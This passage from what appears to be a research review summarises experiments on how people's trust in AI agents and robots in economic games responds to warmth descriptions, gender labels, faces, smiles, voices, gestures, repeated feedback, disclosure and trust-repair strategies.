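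These country analyses were exploratory. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, enough to detect an effect of d = 0.40 reliably but not a smaller one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, a total of 108 comparisons. If the cues had no effect anywhere, chance alone would make about five comparisons look significant on average. The researchers wrote their analysis plan in advance, but an upload problem kept them from formally registering it before they collected data.

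They suggest that people in Japan may be so used to human-like machines that they notice when one seems inauthentic. However, Japanese participants did not find even the version with both sets of cues significantly more human-like than the plainest one. They may simply have disliked the slower replies or the informal style.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that design choices that build trust in one country may undermine it in another. The results for Brazil and Japan justify testing this with larger samples, but they are too uncertain to guide chatbot design for either country.

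### Telling people that an agent is warm

In research on how people judge one another, warmth mainly means good intentions, though it can also mean a friendly manner. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) varied intentions directly in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* by telling participants what the other player wanted.

They recruited 400 US residents, who each played one trust game after reading a short description of the trustee. It was either "a human" or "an AI agent". A warm trustee was a "partner" who "wants what's best for you", while a cold one was an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself. The description also rated the trustee's skill at the game as either 1 or 10 out of 10. Participants had ten tokens, worth a penny each, and sent the following amounts on average:

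| Description of the trustee | Sent to a human | Sent to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| Cold | 4.85 | 3.47 |

Participants sent fewer tokens to AI trustees than to human ones overall (4.89 compared with 5.58), but the whole difference came from the cold trustees. Warmth mattered more for AI trustees, although Samson and Zaleskiewicz had expected it to matter more for humans. Competence raised transfers slightly, from 4.89 to 5.56, and its effect did not differ significantly between AI and human trustees, although they had expected it to matter more for AI.

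People may care less about a machine's earnings than a person's, but this alone can't explain the pattern, because it should also have reduced transfers to the warm AI. Samson and Zaleskiewicz suggest that a cold AI evokes the fear of machines that pursue their own goals against human interests, but they did not measure that fear. Participants might instead have thought that a selfish person could still feel guilty about keeping everything, while a selfish program would not.

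An earlier study, *Warmth and Competence in Human-AI Agent Interactions* (Samson and Zaleśkiewicz, 2025), used written scenarios and found that people attributed less warmth and competence to AI agents than to humans. The gap was larger for warmth. If people already doubt a machine's intentions, a description that confirms those doubts could be especially damaging to trust.

Warm trustees received about two tokens more than cold ones, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain. Warmth also appeared to matter more for AI trustees, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The result only just passed the conventional significance threshold (p = 0.04) and contradicted the researchers' prediction, so it needs to be replicated.

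It is also not very surprising that people send more money to someone who "wants what's best" for them. Participants were almost told that the trustee would return a fair share, and they had no reason to think the experimenters were lying. But a company that describes its own chatbot this way has an obvious interest in being believed. The result therefore shows how much people care about an agent's intentions, but it provides little evidence about whether a designer could persuade them that those intentions are good.

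### Inferring warmth from how an agent plays

People can also judge an agent's intentions from its actions. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), 501 people played a video game called Coins with AI agents that had no character descriptions. Two players, each assigned a different colour, move around a small room collecting coins of both colours. Under the original rules, a player earns one point for each coin they collect, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Together, the players score highest if each collects only their own colour, but a selfish player takes coins of both colours.

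The researchers trained some agents to value only their own score and others to value the other player's score too. They also made half of the agents clumsy by replacing about half their moves with random ones. Participants rated the considerate agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the clumsy agents as less competent than the rest.

In the first two studies, 200 people played with all four agents and said which they preferred. They favoured the considerate agents, and preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled selfish one. McKee and colleagues did not expect this preference for less competent partners. One likely reason is that a skilled selfish agent is better at taking other people's coins.

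The third study measured an actual choice instead of stated preferences. Each of 301 people played one round with a single agent, rated it, and then decided whether to play another round with the same agent or alone. The rules now added two points to every outcome, so nobody could lose points, but a selfish partner could still take coins the participant wanted. The odds of choosing the agent again roughly doubled with each extra unit of perceived warmth, but perceived competence made no significant difference.

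Ratings of warmth and competence also predicted these choices better than participants' scores did. That comparison has the same weakness as other correlations between people's own judgements. But the researchers assigned the agents at random, and the agent a participant met also predicted the choice, so the agents' conduct did affect people's decisions. It is unclear how much of that effect came from perceived warmth.

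Playing another round is a looser measure of trust than sending money, because a participant might choose a partner simply to avoid the boredom of playing alone. Still, the emotional reactions suggest that many people treated the agents as responsible for what they did. One participant complained that a selfish agent was "hateful and mean", while others felt guilty about taking coins from considerate ones. McKee and colleagues note that this guilt conflicts with Karpus and colleagues' finding that people readily exploit cooperative machines.

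Warmth made participants more willing to deal with an agent, whether they read about it or saw it during play. A description asks a participant to accept someone else's word about an agent she has never met, while an agent that repeatedly leaves her coins alone gives her evidence of how it will treat her in the next round. The agent also gives up points by leaving the coins, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing by writing a friendly sentence.

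This may help explain why the sociable version of GPT-4o earned no extra money. It seemed warmer because it showed empathy and asked follow-up questions, but participants could not tell from these how it would divide the points. The Coins agents showed warmth through the behaviour that participants needed to predict. The experiments differed in too many other ways to show whether this explanation is right. A direct test would describe an agent as warm or cold, have it play considerately or selfishly, and measure whether people relied on the description or the behaviour when the two conflicted.

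### Gender labels

People may draw conclusions from an agent's gender label, even though it gives no direct information about the agent's intentions. Bazazi et al. had 402 people in the United Kingdom play the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as humans or AI bots. An icon and a line of text also identified each partner as female, male, non-binary or not identifying with a gender.

| Partner's gender label | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
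|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |

Labeling an AI partner female rather than male raised cooperation by about 15 percentage points. Changing the partner from an AI to a human raised it by only 3 points on average, which was not significant.

Participants also predicted what each partner would do, so Bazazi et al. could separate distrust from exploitation. When people defected against a male partner, human or AI, they expected him to defect too in 82 per cent of cases. Against a female partner, the figure was 51 per cent. In the other 49 per cent of cases, they expected her to cooperate and took advantage of it. Exploitation was most common against female AI. People cooperated more with an AI when it was labelled female, but those who defected were more likely to be exploiting it.

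According to the study's summary, participants distrusted male AI more than they distrusted men. The detailed results do not support this, because distrust was the most common reason for defecting when the partner was a man.

The women in the experiment cooperated more than the men, so expecting more cooperation from women had some basis. An AI with a female label has no such tendency unless someone programs it in. People who treat the label as evidence about the machine will misjudge it, and a company could exploit this by giving its negotiating software a female name.

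Bazazi et al. suggest that the gender labels made the AI partners seem more human, which might explain why overall cooperation with them was nearly as high as with people. They could not test this because they didn't include an AI without gender information. Even "does not identify with a gender" is a description that people normally apply to a person. Participants also saw the labels change between rounds, which may have drawn their attention to gender more than a single named assistant would.

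### Robot faces in investment games

Maya Mathur and David Reichling ran the experiment on robot faces that Alipour and colleagues singled out. According to Discover Magazine's *When Does an Android Become a Creepazoid?*, they collected photographs of 80 real robots from an internet search and asked one group of people to rate how mechanical or human each face looked. Another group then decided how much imaginary money to entrust to the robots in a version of the trust game.

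In Mathur and Reichling's wagering game, mechanical-looking robots received fairly large sums. The amounts fell as the faces became more human-like, then rose again, and the most human-like robots received the most. This dip in wagers resembles the uncanny valley, but it was less robust than the dip in how much people liked the robots. When the researchers looked only at unemotional faces, the dip in liking remained but the dip in wagers disappeared. The wagers also didn't show the same valley with two sets of faces the researchers had created digitally. Some of the original dip in wagers may therefore have come from the robots' expressions rather than from how human they looked.

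Mathur and Reichling interpreted the wagers as a sign that people had considered what the robots intended. iCog's *Trusting the uncanny valley*, a philosophical blog post, objects that people may merely have relied on the robots, as they would on a ladder. The objection is fair, because a wager alone does not show whether a participant thought the robot looked honest or well made. The money was also imaginary, so participants lost no real money if they guessed badly.

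In a later experiment with real bonuses, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) altered a picture of one robot into six images ranging from very mechanical to very human (*Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*). In trust games with 730 people, transfers tended to rise as the images became more human-like, but dropped at the image people found eerie.

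This differs from the result with the four versions of GPT-4o, where human-like cues made no difference to transfers. The experimental design may be part of the reason. Each participant in the robot experiment played with all six images in turn and could compare them, whereas each user of GPT-4o used only one version. People in the robot games also had little except a face to judge by.

Oudah and colleagues attribute the pattern to *agency*, a robot's apparent ability to plan and control its actions. People transferred more to robots whose images suggested more agency, but this finding relied on averages for only six images, which may also have differed in attractiveness. So the researchers ran another experiment, with 150 new participants, and described the robot's abilities in words. People sent more to robots described as "capable of planning actions and exercising self-control", and whether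 the accompanying picture looked mechanical or human no longer made a significant difference. A face may influence people mainly when they know little else about an agent, though an experiment of this size could have missed a small effect of the picture.

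## Emotional expression and body language in games

An expression that changes with events in a game can give the other player more information than a still photograph of a robot, because it may show how the agent evaluates the latest result. For example, a partner that looks sorry after taking most of the points seems less likely to do it again than one that looks pleased.

### From an expression to the next move

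*Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2014) explains how people could draw such conclusions. It starts from theories in which emotions arise from how a person judges, or *appraises*, an event in light of her goals, not from the event alone. She feels joy if the event helps her goals and sadness if it hinders them. When it hinders them, she feels anger if she blames someone else and regret if she blames herself.

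An observer can work backwards through this process, which de Melo and colleagues call *reverse appraisal*. She uses the outcome and the other player's expression to infer how he judged the outcome, then what he wants and what he will probably do next. She needs to know the outcome as well as the expression, because the same smile can indicate different goals in different situations.

*The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (de Melo and Terada, 2020) used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other gets 2. When the partner smiles after both cooperate, his smile suggests that he is content with 5 points each and will cooperate again, because he could have had 7 by defecting. If he showed regret instead, he would probably be thinking of the 2 extra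 points he missed.

Now suppose she cooperated and he defected, leaving him with 7 points and her with 2. A smile from him suggests that he is happy to gain at her expense and will try it again, while regret suggests that he wishes he had cooperated.

These predictions help her only because the game continues, since defecting always earns her more points in a single round. Over many rounds, defecting against a cooperative partner gains her 2 points once, then loses her 2 points in every later round in which both defect instead of cooperating. A partner's smile after mutual cooperation is a reason to think the cooperation is worth preserving.

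A simpler explanation of why smiles might matter is that people may catch a partner's good mood and cooperate because they feel cheerful themselves. If so, a smile should increase cooperation after any outcome, whereas reverse appraisal implies that a smile can also reduce it after some outcomes.

### The same strategy with different expressions

De Melo and colleagues first tested their account with 40 people at a business school, most of them students. Each played 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with Ethan, a virtual character with an animated face, and every point improved their chances in a $100 lottery. Ethan always defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move (*tit-for-tat*). One version of Ethan smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting the participant, while the other did the reverse.

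Participants cooperated in 45 per cent of rounds with the first version and 24 per cent with the second. This difference is fairly large (d ≈ 0.7), but with so few people the true effect could be much smaller. The experiment also changed Ethan's reactions to two outcomes at once, so it does not show which reaction mattered.

In a second experiment, De Melo and colleagues asked 926 people online to imagine the first round of a game and rate, from 1 to 7, how likely Ethan was to cooperate in the next. Some people saw only his facial reaction. Others read only what he thought of the outcome, either "I like this outcome" for joy or "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it" for regret. Another group saw both, and the results were much the same as for either alone.

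| Outcome and emotion | No reaction | Face | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, joy | 3.70 | 4.93 | 4.68 |
| Both cooperated, regret | 3.98 | 2.90 | 2.44 |
| Ethan exploited the participant, joy | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.98 |
| Ethan exploited the participant, regret | 3.21 | 4.63 | 5.02 |

Three of the four rows fit the theory well. The exception is the smile after exploitation, which lowered expectations no more than a blank face did. Participants may have assumed that Ethan was pleased with himself anyway, or their expectations may already have been too low to fall much further. So in the first experiment, Ethan's regret after exploiting people probably mattered more than his gloating.

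In another experiment, with 1,256 people, participants expected less cooperation from Ethan if he smiled after both players had defected. This result is hard to explain by participants simply catching his good mood.

The theory's middle step, in which people infer how Ethan judged the outcome, is harder to test. De Melo and colleagues found that participants' ratings of his judgements statistically accounted for much of the effect of his expressions. This evidence has the same weakness as the correlations in the investment adviser study, because nobody assigned the ratings at random. In a final experiment, therefore, 426 people read Ethan's judgement instead of seeing his face, and their expectations followed a similar pattern. This is better evidence, but "I blame myself" is also close to an apology, and people may forgive someone who apologises without reasoning about his goals. The participants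 also only imagined playing the game.

### When an agent's expression and strategy conflict

Expressions may have had so much influence because tit-for-tat leaves some doubt about a partner's intentions. De Melo and Terada tested expressions with partners whose play was more one-sided. They had 321 Americans play 20 rounds for tickets in a $30 lottery. The participants believed they were playing with other people, but a program chose the moves and animated the faces.

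Half of the participants played with a generous partner, which always cooperated after the participant had cooperated and sometimes after the participant had defected. The other half played with an extortionist, which defected in the first round and whenever the participant had just defected. After both had cooperated, it cooperated again only 69 per cent of the time. Within each half, the partner's expressions were either cooperative or competitive, much like those of the two Ethans.

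Generous play raised participants' cooperation rate by about 31 percentage points compared with extortion, while cooperative expressions raised it by about 10 points compared with competitive ones. A designer who wants people to cooperate with an agent should therefore prioritize its strategy over its expressions.

De Melo and Terada conclude that expressions matter when a partner is generous but not when it is an extortionist. Participants did rate the extortionist's emotions as less genuine than the generous partner's (4.0 versus 4.9 out of 7). Expressions had a significant effect only with the generous partner, but the standard test of whether the two effects differed fell just short of significance (p = 0.068), so the evidence for the conclusion is weaker than it looks. The researchers also report a much clearer result from a test that compared people who met a generous partner with cooperative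 expressions against the other three groups combined. Two of those groups faced the extortionist, so the large effect of strategy could have produced that result on its own.

Friendly expressions can also backfire. *Emotional Signaling in a Social Dilemma* calls it a robust finding that, in competitive situations, happy-looking players invite exploitation and angry ones avoid it. This is consistent with reverse appraisal, since a contented opponent seems unlikely to demand more. In one of the experiments it cites, people exploited a smiling virtual human even though they knew they were playing against a program. De Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues (2018), in *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing*, found that people cooperated equally little with human-controlled and software-controlled characters when the characters' expressions signalled an intention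 to compete.

### How quickly a smile appears

People also pay attention to how a face moves. Earlier research had found that posed smiles tend to appear and disappear faster than smiles of real enjoyment. Krumhuber, Manstead and colleagues (2007), in *Facial Dynamics as Indicators of Trustworthiness and Cooperative Behavior*, used this difference to animate the mouths of three women in short videos. Both kinds of smile lasted 4.8 seconds. The "authentic" smile took 0.8 seconds to form and about two seconds to fade. The "fake" smile took about 0.4 seconds to form and the same to fade, and stayed at full strength in between.

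In the first experiment, 48 students chose which of three women to play a trust game with, for imaginary money. About 60 per cent chose the woman with the authentic smile, a third chose the one with the fake smile, and 6 per cent chose the one who did not smile.

The second experiment used real money and assigned each of 90 students a partner. A student could keep £1 or trust her partner, who could then leave her with 80p or give her the chance to take £1.20. By the formula for the two-choice game, trusting had the higher expected payoff if the chance of cooperation was above one half (20p divided by 40p). Ninety-three per cent of students whose partner smiled authentically trusted her, compared with 63 per cent for the fake smile and 30 per cent for the neutral face.

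These differences are very large for a change in a few seconds of video, even with only 30 students in each group. The instructions may have contributed to them. Krumhuber and colleagues told students that the video showed the woman being asked about her likely strategy in this game, so the smile looked like part of her answer. Students also knew almost nothing else about her and stood to lose only 20p.

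The fake smile earned more trust than no smile, which is surprising because a person who fakes a smile might be hiding something. Krumhuber and colleagues suggest that people expect others to smile when introducing themselves, so a blank face seems unfriendly. The students believed their partner was human, and they might not expect a virtual assistant to smile.

### Smiling voices

Smiling changes the shape of the vocal tract, and listeners can hear the difference. In her doctoral thesis, *The impact of voice on trust attributions*, Torre (2017) tested whether an audible smile leads people to invest more. She recorded women reading sentences in their normal voices and again after watching funny videos, when they sounded amused. For course credit, 108 students each played two 20-round investment games with virtual players that used these recordings. Some virtual players were generous, returning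 more than the student had invested, and others were mean, returning less.

Students invested an average of £4.58 with virtual players that had smiling voices and £4.38 with those that had neutral ones. The players' behaviour had a much larger effect, with average investments of £5.63 for generous players and £3.31 for mean ones. Students still invested more with smiling voices when the player was mean, averaging £3.41 compared with £3.20 for neutral voices.

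The smile affected students' ratings of the player more than it affected their investments. After each game, students rated the player's honesty and sincerity on a seven-point scale. Smiling raised these ratings by about half a point, a third of the effect of generous play, but its effect on investments was only about a twelfth of that of generous play. A researcher who had relied on the questionnaire would have greatly overestimated the importance of the voice.

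These results are less certain because of a technical error involving the two of the four speakers who had Birmingham accents. Students heard one of them only as a generous player and the other only as a mean one. When Torre analysed the other two speakers alone, smiling had no significant effect, though with half the data the analysis could easily have missed one. A later article by Torre and colleagues, *If your device could smile* (2020), also reports that smiling voices increased trust in an investment game, and that this effect persisted when the agent proved untrustworthy.

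This need not conflict with reverse appraisal, which implies that a cheerful partner who keeps returning too little should seem to enjoy cheating. Torre's speakers sounded amused whatever had just happened, so students had little reason to hear their tone as a reaction to the amount returned. They may have liked the smiling voices more, as they said they did, or caught some of the good mood.

### A robot with shifty gestures

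People judge strangers by their gestures as well as their faces and voices. In an experiment published in 2012, psychologists and robot designers in the United States looked for gestures that reveal selfish intentions, then programmed a robot to make them.

In the first experiment, 86 students talked in pairs for five minutes, either face to face or by text, before learning that they would play a game. Each student had four tokens, each worth $1 if kept or $2 to the partner if given away. Students who had talked face to face gave away about as many tokens as the others but predicted their partners' generosity more accurately, which suggests that they had seen something that helped them judge their partners.

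The researchers then coded 12 kinds of behaviour in the videos. No single gesture predicted how much a student gave, but a set of four did. Students who more often touched their hands, touched their faces, crossed their arms and leaned away gave fewer tokens, and their partners gave them fewer too. The researchers had picked this set partly by looking at the same data, so the pattern could have been a coincidence.

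To test this, the researchers needed a partner who could make these gestures on command and no others by accident, which even trained actors find difficult. They used Nexi, a humanoid robot with an expressive face and movable arms. Sixty-four people each talked with Nexi for ten minutes before playing the token game. A woman in another room supplied Nexi's voice, and a second operator controlled its gestures. The woman did not know whether the robot was making the four gestures or neutral ones.

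People trusted Nexi less when it made the four gestures, although they liked it just as much. Those who trusted it less also expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer. Whether Nexi made the gestures was assigned at random, so the gestures very probably caused the drop in reported trust. The link between lower trust and smaller gifts is only a correlation, and the estimated effect of the gestures on giving through lower trust is small, about a fifth of a token out of four.

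### When an expression is evidence

Nexi's crossed arms were unrelated to how many tokens it would give. The smiles in Krumhuber and colleagues' paid experiment were also unrelated to the program's behavior, because it always cooperated if students trusted it, whichever face they had seen. In both cases people judged the agent by a rule that may work with human beings but did not apply to it.

An expression is evidence of good intentions only if well-meaning partners show it more often than others do. Suppose a player thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that her partner will cooperate, which is too low to justify trusting in Krumhuber and colleagues' game. If 80 per cent of cooperative partners smile warmly but only 40 per cent of selfish ones do, a warm smile should raise her estimate to

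(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.57,

and trusting becomes worthwhile. If selfish partners also smile warmly 80 per cent of the time, her estimate should stay at 40 per cent. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* uses this kind of reasoning to model how people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma combine a partner's moves and expressions to infer how much he cares about others' payoffs.

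Among people, a genuine smile may indicate that someone will cooperate. It involves muscles around the eyes that most people find hard to control, so a cheat cannot always fake one. According to the Max Planck Society's *Smiling builds trust*, an experiment found that people whose smiles others rated as genuine were more cooperative on average. Honest people also smiled this way more often when more money was at stake, which the researchers take as a sign that doing so requires effort. But the connection depends on the situation. *Emotional Expressivity as a Signal of Cooperation* describes a study in which such smiles were associated with generosity when people showed them while sharing money with a friend, but not while waiting for the experiment to start.

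Once an animator has made a slow, convincing smile, a selfish agent can show it as easily as a cooperative one, and as often as its maker likes. Effort spent on the animation is evidence that the maker wanted people to trust the agent, but both honest and dishonest makers want that.

An agent's expressions could still become informative if its software derived them from the same goals that determine its moves. De Melo and colleagues suggest something similar, using appraisal theory to translate a machine's goals into signals that people can read. An agent built to value joint gains would then smile after mutual cooperation because the outcome met its goals. But a user cannot tell from the smile whether the software works this way. She would have to learn from experience that the agent's expressions match what it does next, or rely on someone who had inspected the system.

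Promises raise the same problem, since a robot can make one at no cost and need not feel guilty about breaking it. In *Do we trust social robots*, a robot's promise increased people's trust in a trust game, but only among those who saw the robot as very similar to a human. The researchers found a similar pattern when a person replaced the robot, but not when a plain computer did. Some people seem to give a robot's promise as much weight as a person's if the robot seems human enough.

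Few experiments played for money have tested these ideas with the expressive voice agents and language models that people now use. The experiment with four versions of GPT-4o came close, but the chatbot expressed its friendliness before the game, not in reaction to how either player behaved in it. *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, by Schanke, Burtch and Ray, used the investment game with voice agents. It varied whether the agent disclosed that it was a machine and whether it copied the user's voice, but did not vary the agent's emotions. Most of the evidence therefore comes from animated faces and recorded sentences that researchers chose in advance.

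A useful next experiment would have people play repeatedly for money with an agent that comments aloud on each result. For half of them, the agent's warm or cold tone would reflect what it was about to do. For the other half, the tone would vary as much but at random. If people in the second group continued to send more money after a warm comment, designers could profit from emotional displays that mean nothing. If they learned to ignore the tone while the first group learned to use it, expressive agents would be less dangerous, at least to people who get quick, clear feedback.

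## How trust changes over repeated interaction

When people play many rounds with the same partner, researchers can see how quickly people learn what the partner is like and how long first impressions last, which a single decision cannot show. If a partner keeps everything several times, a trustor who sent half her money because she was optimistic about him will probably send less, while one who always sends half may keep doing so.

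### A simple learning rule

Researchers often model this kind of learning with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which began as a theory of Pavlovian conditioning. After each round,

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation).

In a simple version of the trust game, the expectation is how likely the trustor thinks her partner is to return money. The outcome is 1 if he does and 0 if he doesn't. The *prediction error* is the outcome minus the expectation. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, is the share of that error she adds to her expectation.

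Suppose she starts at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.3. Her partner returns money twice and then keeps it:

| Round | Outcome | Old expectation | Prediction error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returned (1) | 0.500 | +0.500 | 0.650 |
| 2 | Returned (1) | 0.650 | +0.350 | 0.755 |
| 3 | Kept (0) | 0.755 | −0.755 | 0.529 |

The second return raises her expectation less than the first because it surprises her less. The betrayal in the third round surprises her more than either return, and it lowers her expectation almost to where it started. Many models allow different learning rates for gains and losses. If her learning rate for losses were 0.1, the betrayal would have lowered her expectation only to 0.68.

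First impressions last longer when people learn slowly. If one person starts with an expectation of 0.8 and another with 0.4, and both see the same ten outcomes, the gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to about 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.3, but only to about 0.14 with a rate of 0.1. This assumes that both keep playing. Someone who is too pessimistic to send any money may never find out what her partner would have returned, so a bad first impression can last indefinitely.

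Researchers cannot observe a learning rate directly, so they look for the values that best reproduce a participant's choices. They usually include another parameter for how randomly the participant chooses, because someone who keeps sending money to a bad partner might be learning slowly, or might have learned that the partner is bad but be choosing carelessly.

### Reacting to losses

In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) fitted models of this kind to the choices of 148 people. Each participant played 20 rounds with each of six trustees, who had different pictures and were labelled as human or AI. A program made all the trustees' decisions. It returned money with a probability of 25, 50 or 75 per cent, depending on the trustee, and participants had to work out these probabilities as they played.

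At first, participants were about as willing to invest in trustees labelled AI as in those labelled human, and the model's estimates of their initial expectations did not differ significantly either. They learned from gains at similar rates with both, but they learned more slowly from losses when the trustee was labelled AI and were less likely to stop investing after it kept their money. Over the 20 rounds, they came to invest more often in AI trustees than in human ones.

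Tan and colleagues describe trust in AI as more resilient, but it was also less discriminating. Investment in human trustees fell more steeply when they returned money less often, while the return probability made no significant difference to how investment in AI trustees changed over time. In Lee and See's terms, trust in the AI trustees had poorer resolution. By the model's estimates, participants also chose more randomly with AI, so some of what looks like tolerance may have been experimentation or inattention.

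A conference poster by Guigon, Topel and Charpentier (2025), *Individual differences in dynamic belief updating during trust learning*, reports a similar difference in how people react to losses. 334 people played 60 rounds in a social condition and 60 in a machine condition, again with programmed partners. The experimenters quadrupled whatever participants sent, so participants gained if the partner returned more than a quarter of the quadrupled amount. Participants changed the amount they sent more after a loss than after a gain, especially in the social condition. Guigon and colleagues see this as a sign of betrayal aversion.

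The best model had four learning rates, one for gains and one for losses in each condition, but it described only 73 per cent of participants. The others seemed to follow simpler habits, such as sending a high amount after a gain and a low one after a loss. An average learning rate can therefore misrepresent the way many individuals decide.

Betrayal aversion could explain why people react more strongly to losing money to a person than to a machine. Or they may see a person's betrayal as a sign of character and a machine's as a random result. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, both kinds of loss were random, so any participants who saw losses to the "humans" as signs of character were mistaken.

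Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Who is AI?*, found that labelling players as human or AI did not change how fast investors learned. They had 84 pairs of people play 40 rounds together, with instructions that cast each player as either a human or an AI. The labels did affect how much players gave. Trustees returned less to investors labelled as AI, and investors who played the part of an AI sent less. This is a less direct test of how people learn about machines, because participants sometimes played the AI themselves and their partners were always real people who reacted to them.

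People can also learn how much to trust partners in general. *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless* describes a 50-round trust game in which the partners, presented as human or AI, were either trustworthy or untrustworthy. Over time, people invested more in the trustworthy partners and less in the untrustworthy ones, even when they met a different partner in every round.

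### Learning about bots as a group

If people generalise from one partner to the next, a label may help by showing which partners belong together. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three experiments with 975 people. In most groups, five people acted as selectors, and the candidates they could invest in were five other people and five GPT-4o bots.

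In each round, a selector had 10 points and met two candidates. She asked both the same question, read their replies, and then either invested her points in one or kept them. The experimenters tripled any investment, and the chosen candidate returned as many of the 30 points as he had decided to. Selectors met a new combination of candidates each round, so they could learn what bots and humans were generally like but could not build a relationship with one partner.

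The bots were much better partners in the first experiment, returning 19 points on average, compared with 11 for the human candidates in the same groups. But when nothing identified the bots, selectors chose them no more often than humans (41 per cent of the time, compared with 45). Selectors could have used the length of the replies, because the bots' were more than twice as long. Always picking the longer reply would have found the most profitable candidate in 76 per cent of rounds, whereas selectors found that candidate in 63 per cent even in the second half of the game. They also said they expected nearly the same from bots and humans. Analysis with a learning model suggested that they attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' stinginess to bots.

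In the second experiment, some selectors could see which candidates were bots. They avoided bots at first, choosing them 36 per cent of the time in the first two rounds, compared with 53 per cent for humans. They did this even though they predicted, on average, that bots would return more (13.7 points, compared with 12.1 for humans). Some may have preferred to give the money to a person, who could take the points home as a bonus.

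By the second half of this ten-round game, selectors chose bots 54 per cent of the time and humans 39 per cent. The same reversal occurred in an 18-round experiment. Labels let selectors update their expectations of bots and humans separately, and they learned to believe the bots' promises and discount the humans'. Without labels, selectors in the longer game increasingly kept their points rather than investing them.

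The initial reluctance seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that the label made no difference at the start. The results may differ because Tan and colleagues' participants decided only whether to invest in one trustee, while Jiang and colleagues' selectors usually had to pass over a person to choose a bot.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the long-term benefits of disclosure may outweigh its short-term drawbacks. But their game made it unusually easy to learn how the bots behaved. After each round, selectors saw what both candidates had decided to return, so even a selector who avoided bots could discover that they were generous. People who avoid chatbots in daily life don't get this information. The bots also stayed generous regardless of how people treated them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, someone who starts by defecting may cause the machine to defect too, and so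 never see the cooperation that would have changed her mind.

### Slower loss of trust in human-like agents

The studies so far changed what people believed their partner was. The three experiments in *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) also made the partner's advice gradually less reliable. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. Trust in the more human-like advisers held up better, which de Visser and colleagues call *trust resilience*. The difference was greater when participants faced more uncertainty.

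Tan and colleagues' participants were instead more forgiving of AI than of humans, possibly because they experienced a different kind of failure. A trustee who keeps the money has apparently chosen to, which is worse coming from a person. An adviser who gets something wrong has made a mistake, which people may excuse more readily in a person because they expect a computer to be accurate. If this is right, human-likeness protects performance trust better than moral trust. None of these studies compared the two kinds of failure directly.

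A replication also casts some doubt on this resilience. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) asked 60 people to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, participants guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer. The agent was a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, and its reliability fell from 100 per cent to 67.5, then 50, then zero. Trust declined differently for the four agents, but the study found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

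The replication was small, and every participant dealt with all four agents. If the words were divided evenly, each participant saw only six from each agent at each level of reliability, and so had little time to form an attachment to one agent or notice a gradual decline. The replication therefore doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that a human-like appearance alone won't reliably slow the loss of trust.

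Even if it does, the benefit depends on why the agent failed. Suppose two tenants each think a chatbot has a 95 per cent chance of being right about tenancy law, and each will stop following its advice if that figure drops below 60 per cent. After an error, the first has a learning rate of 0.5, while the second, who likes the chatbot's friendly manner, has a learning rate of 0.1.

If the chatbot makes one rare mistake, the first tenant's expectation drops to 0.48. She stops using a chatbot that is still right 95 per cent of the time and may never learn that she overreacted. The second tenant's expectation drops to 0.86, so she keeps using it and getting good advice.

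Suppose instead that the law changes and the chatbot keeps giving the old answers, which are now all wrong. The first tenant stops following its advice after one bad answer. The second follows five before her expectation falls below 0.6, and any of them could cost her a court fee. Reacting slowly to errors helps when they are rare but does harm once they are the norm. A friendly face or voice does not help her tell whether an error is a rare slip or a sign that the chatbot has become unreliable.

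### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Studies of *trust repair* mostly test four things a robot might say after a failure, such as bringing the wrong box. It can apologise, deny that it was at fault, explain what went wrong, or promise to do better. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers think apologies work by encouraging forgiveness and explanations by giving the person information. A denial is an attempt to shift the blame, and a promise directs attention to the future.

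Experiments with robots have produced mixed results for all four. One reason is that researchers use the same word for different things. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise not to repeat the mistake and a request for forgiveness. Several studies have found that expressing regret helps trust recover, but a robot's apology in one experiment may include an explanation and a promise that are missing from the apology in another.

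How much trust a robot regains also depends on whether it accepts the blame. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* describes two studies in which a robot regained more trust by blaming itself than by blaming something else. In one, for example, the robot could blame its own timidity about asking questions or the ambiguity of the question. Denials generally restore less trust than apologies in which the robot blames itself, and *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that a denial can be worse than saying nothing.

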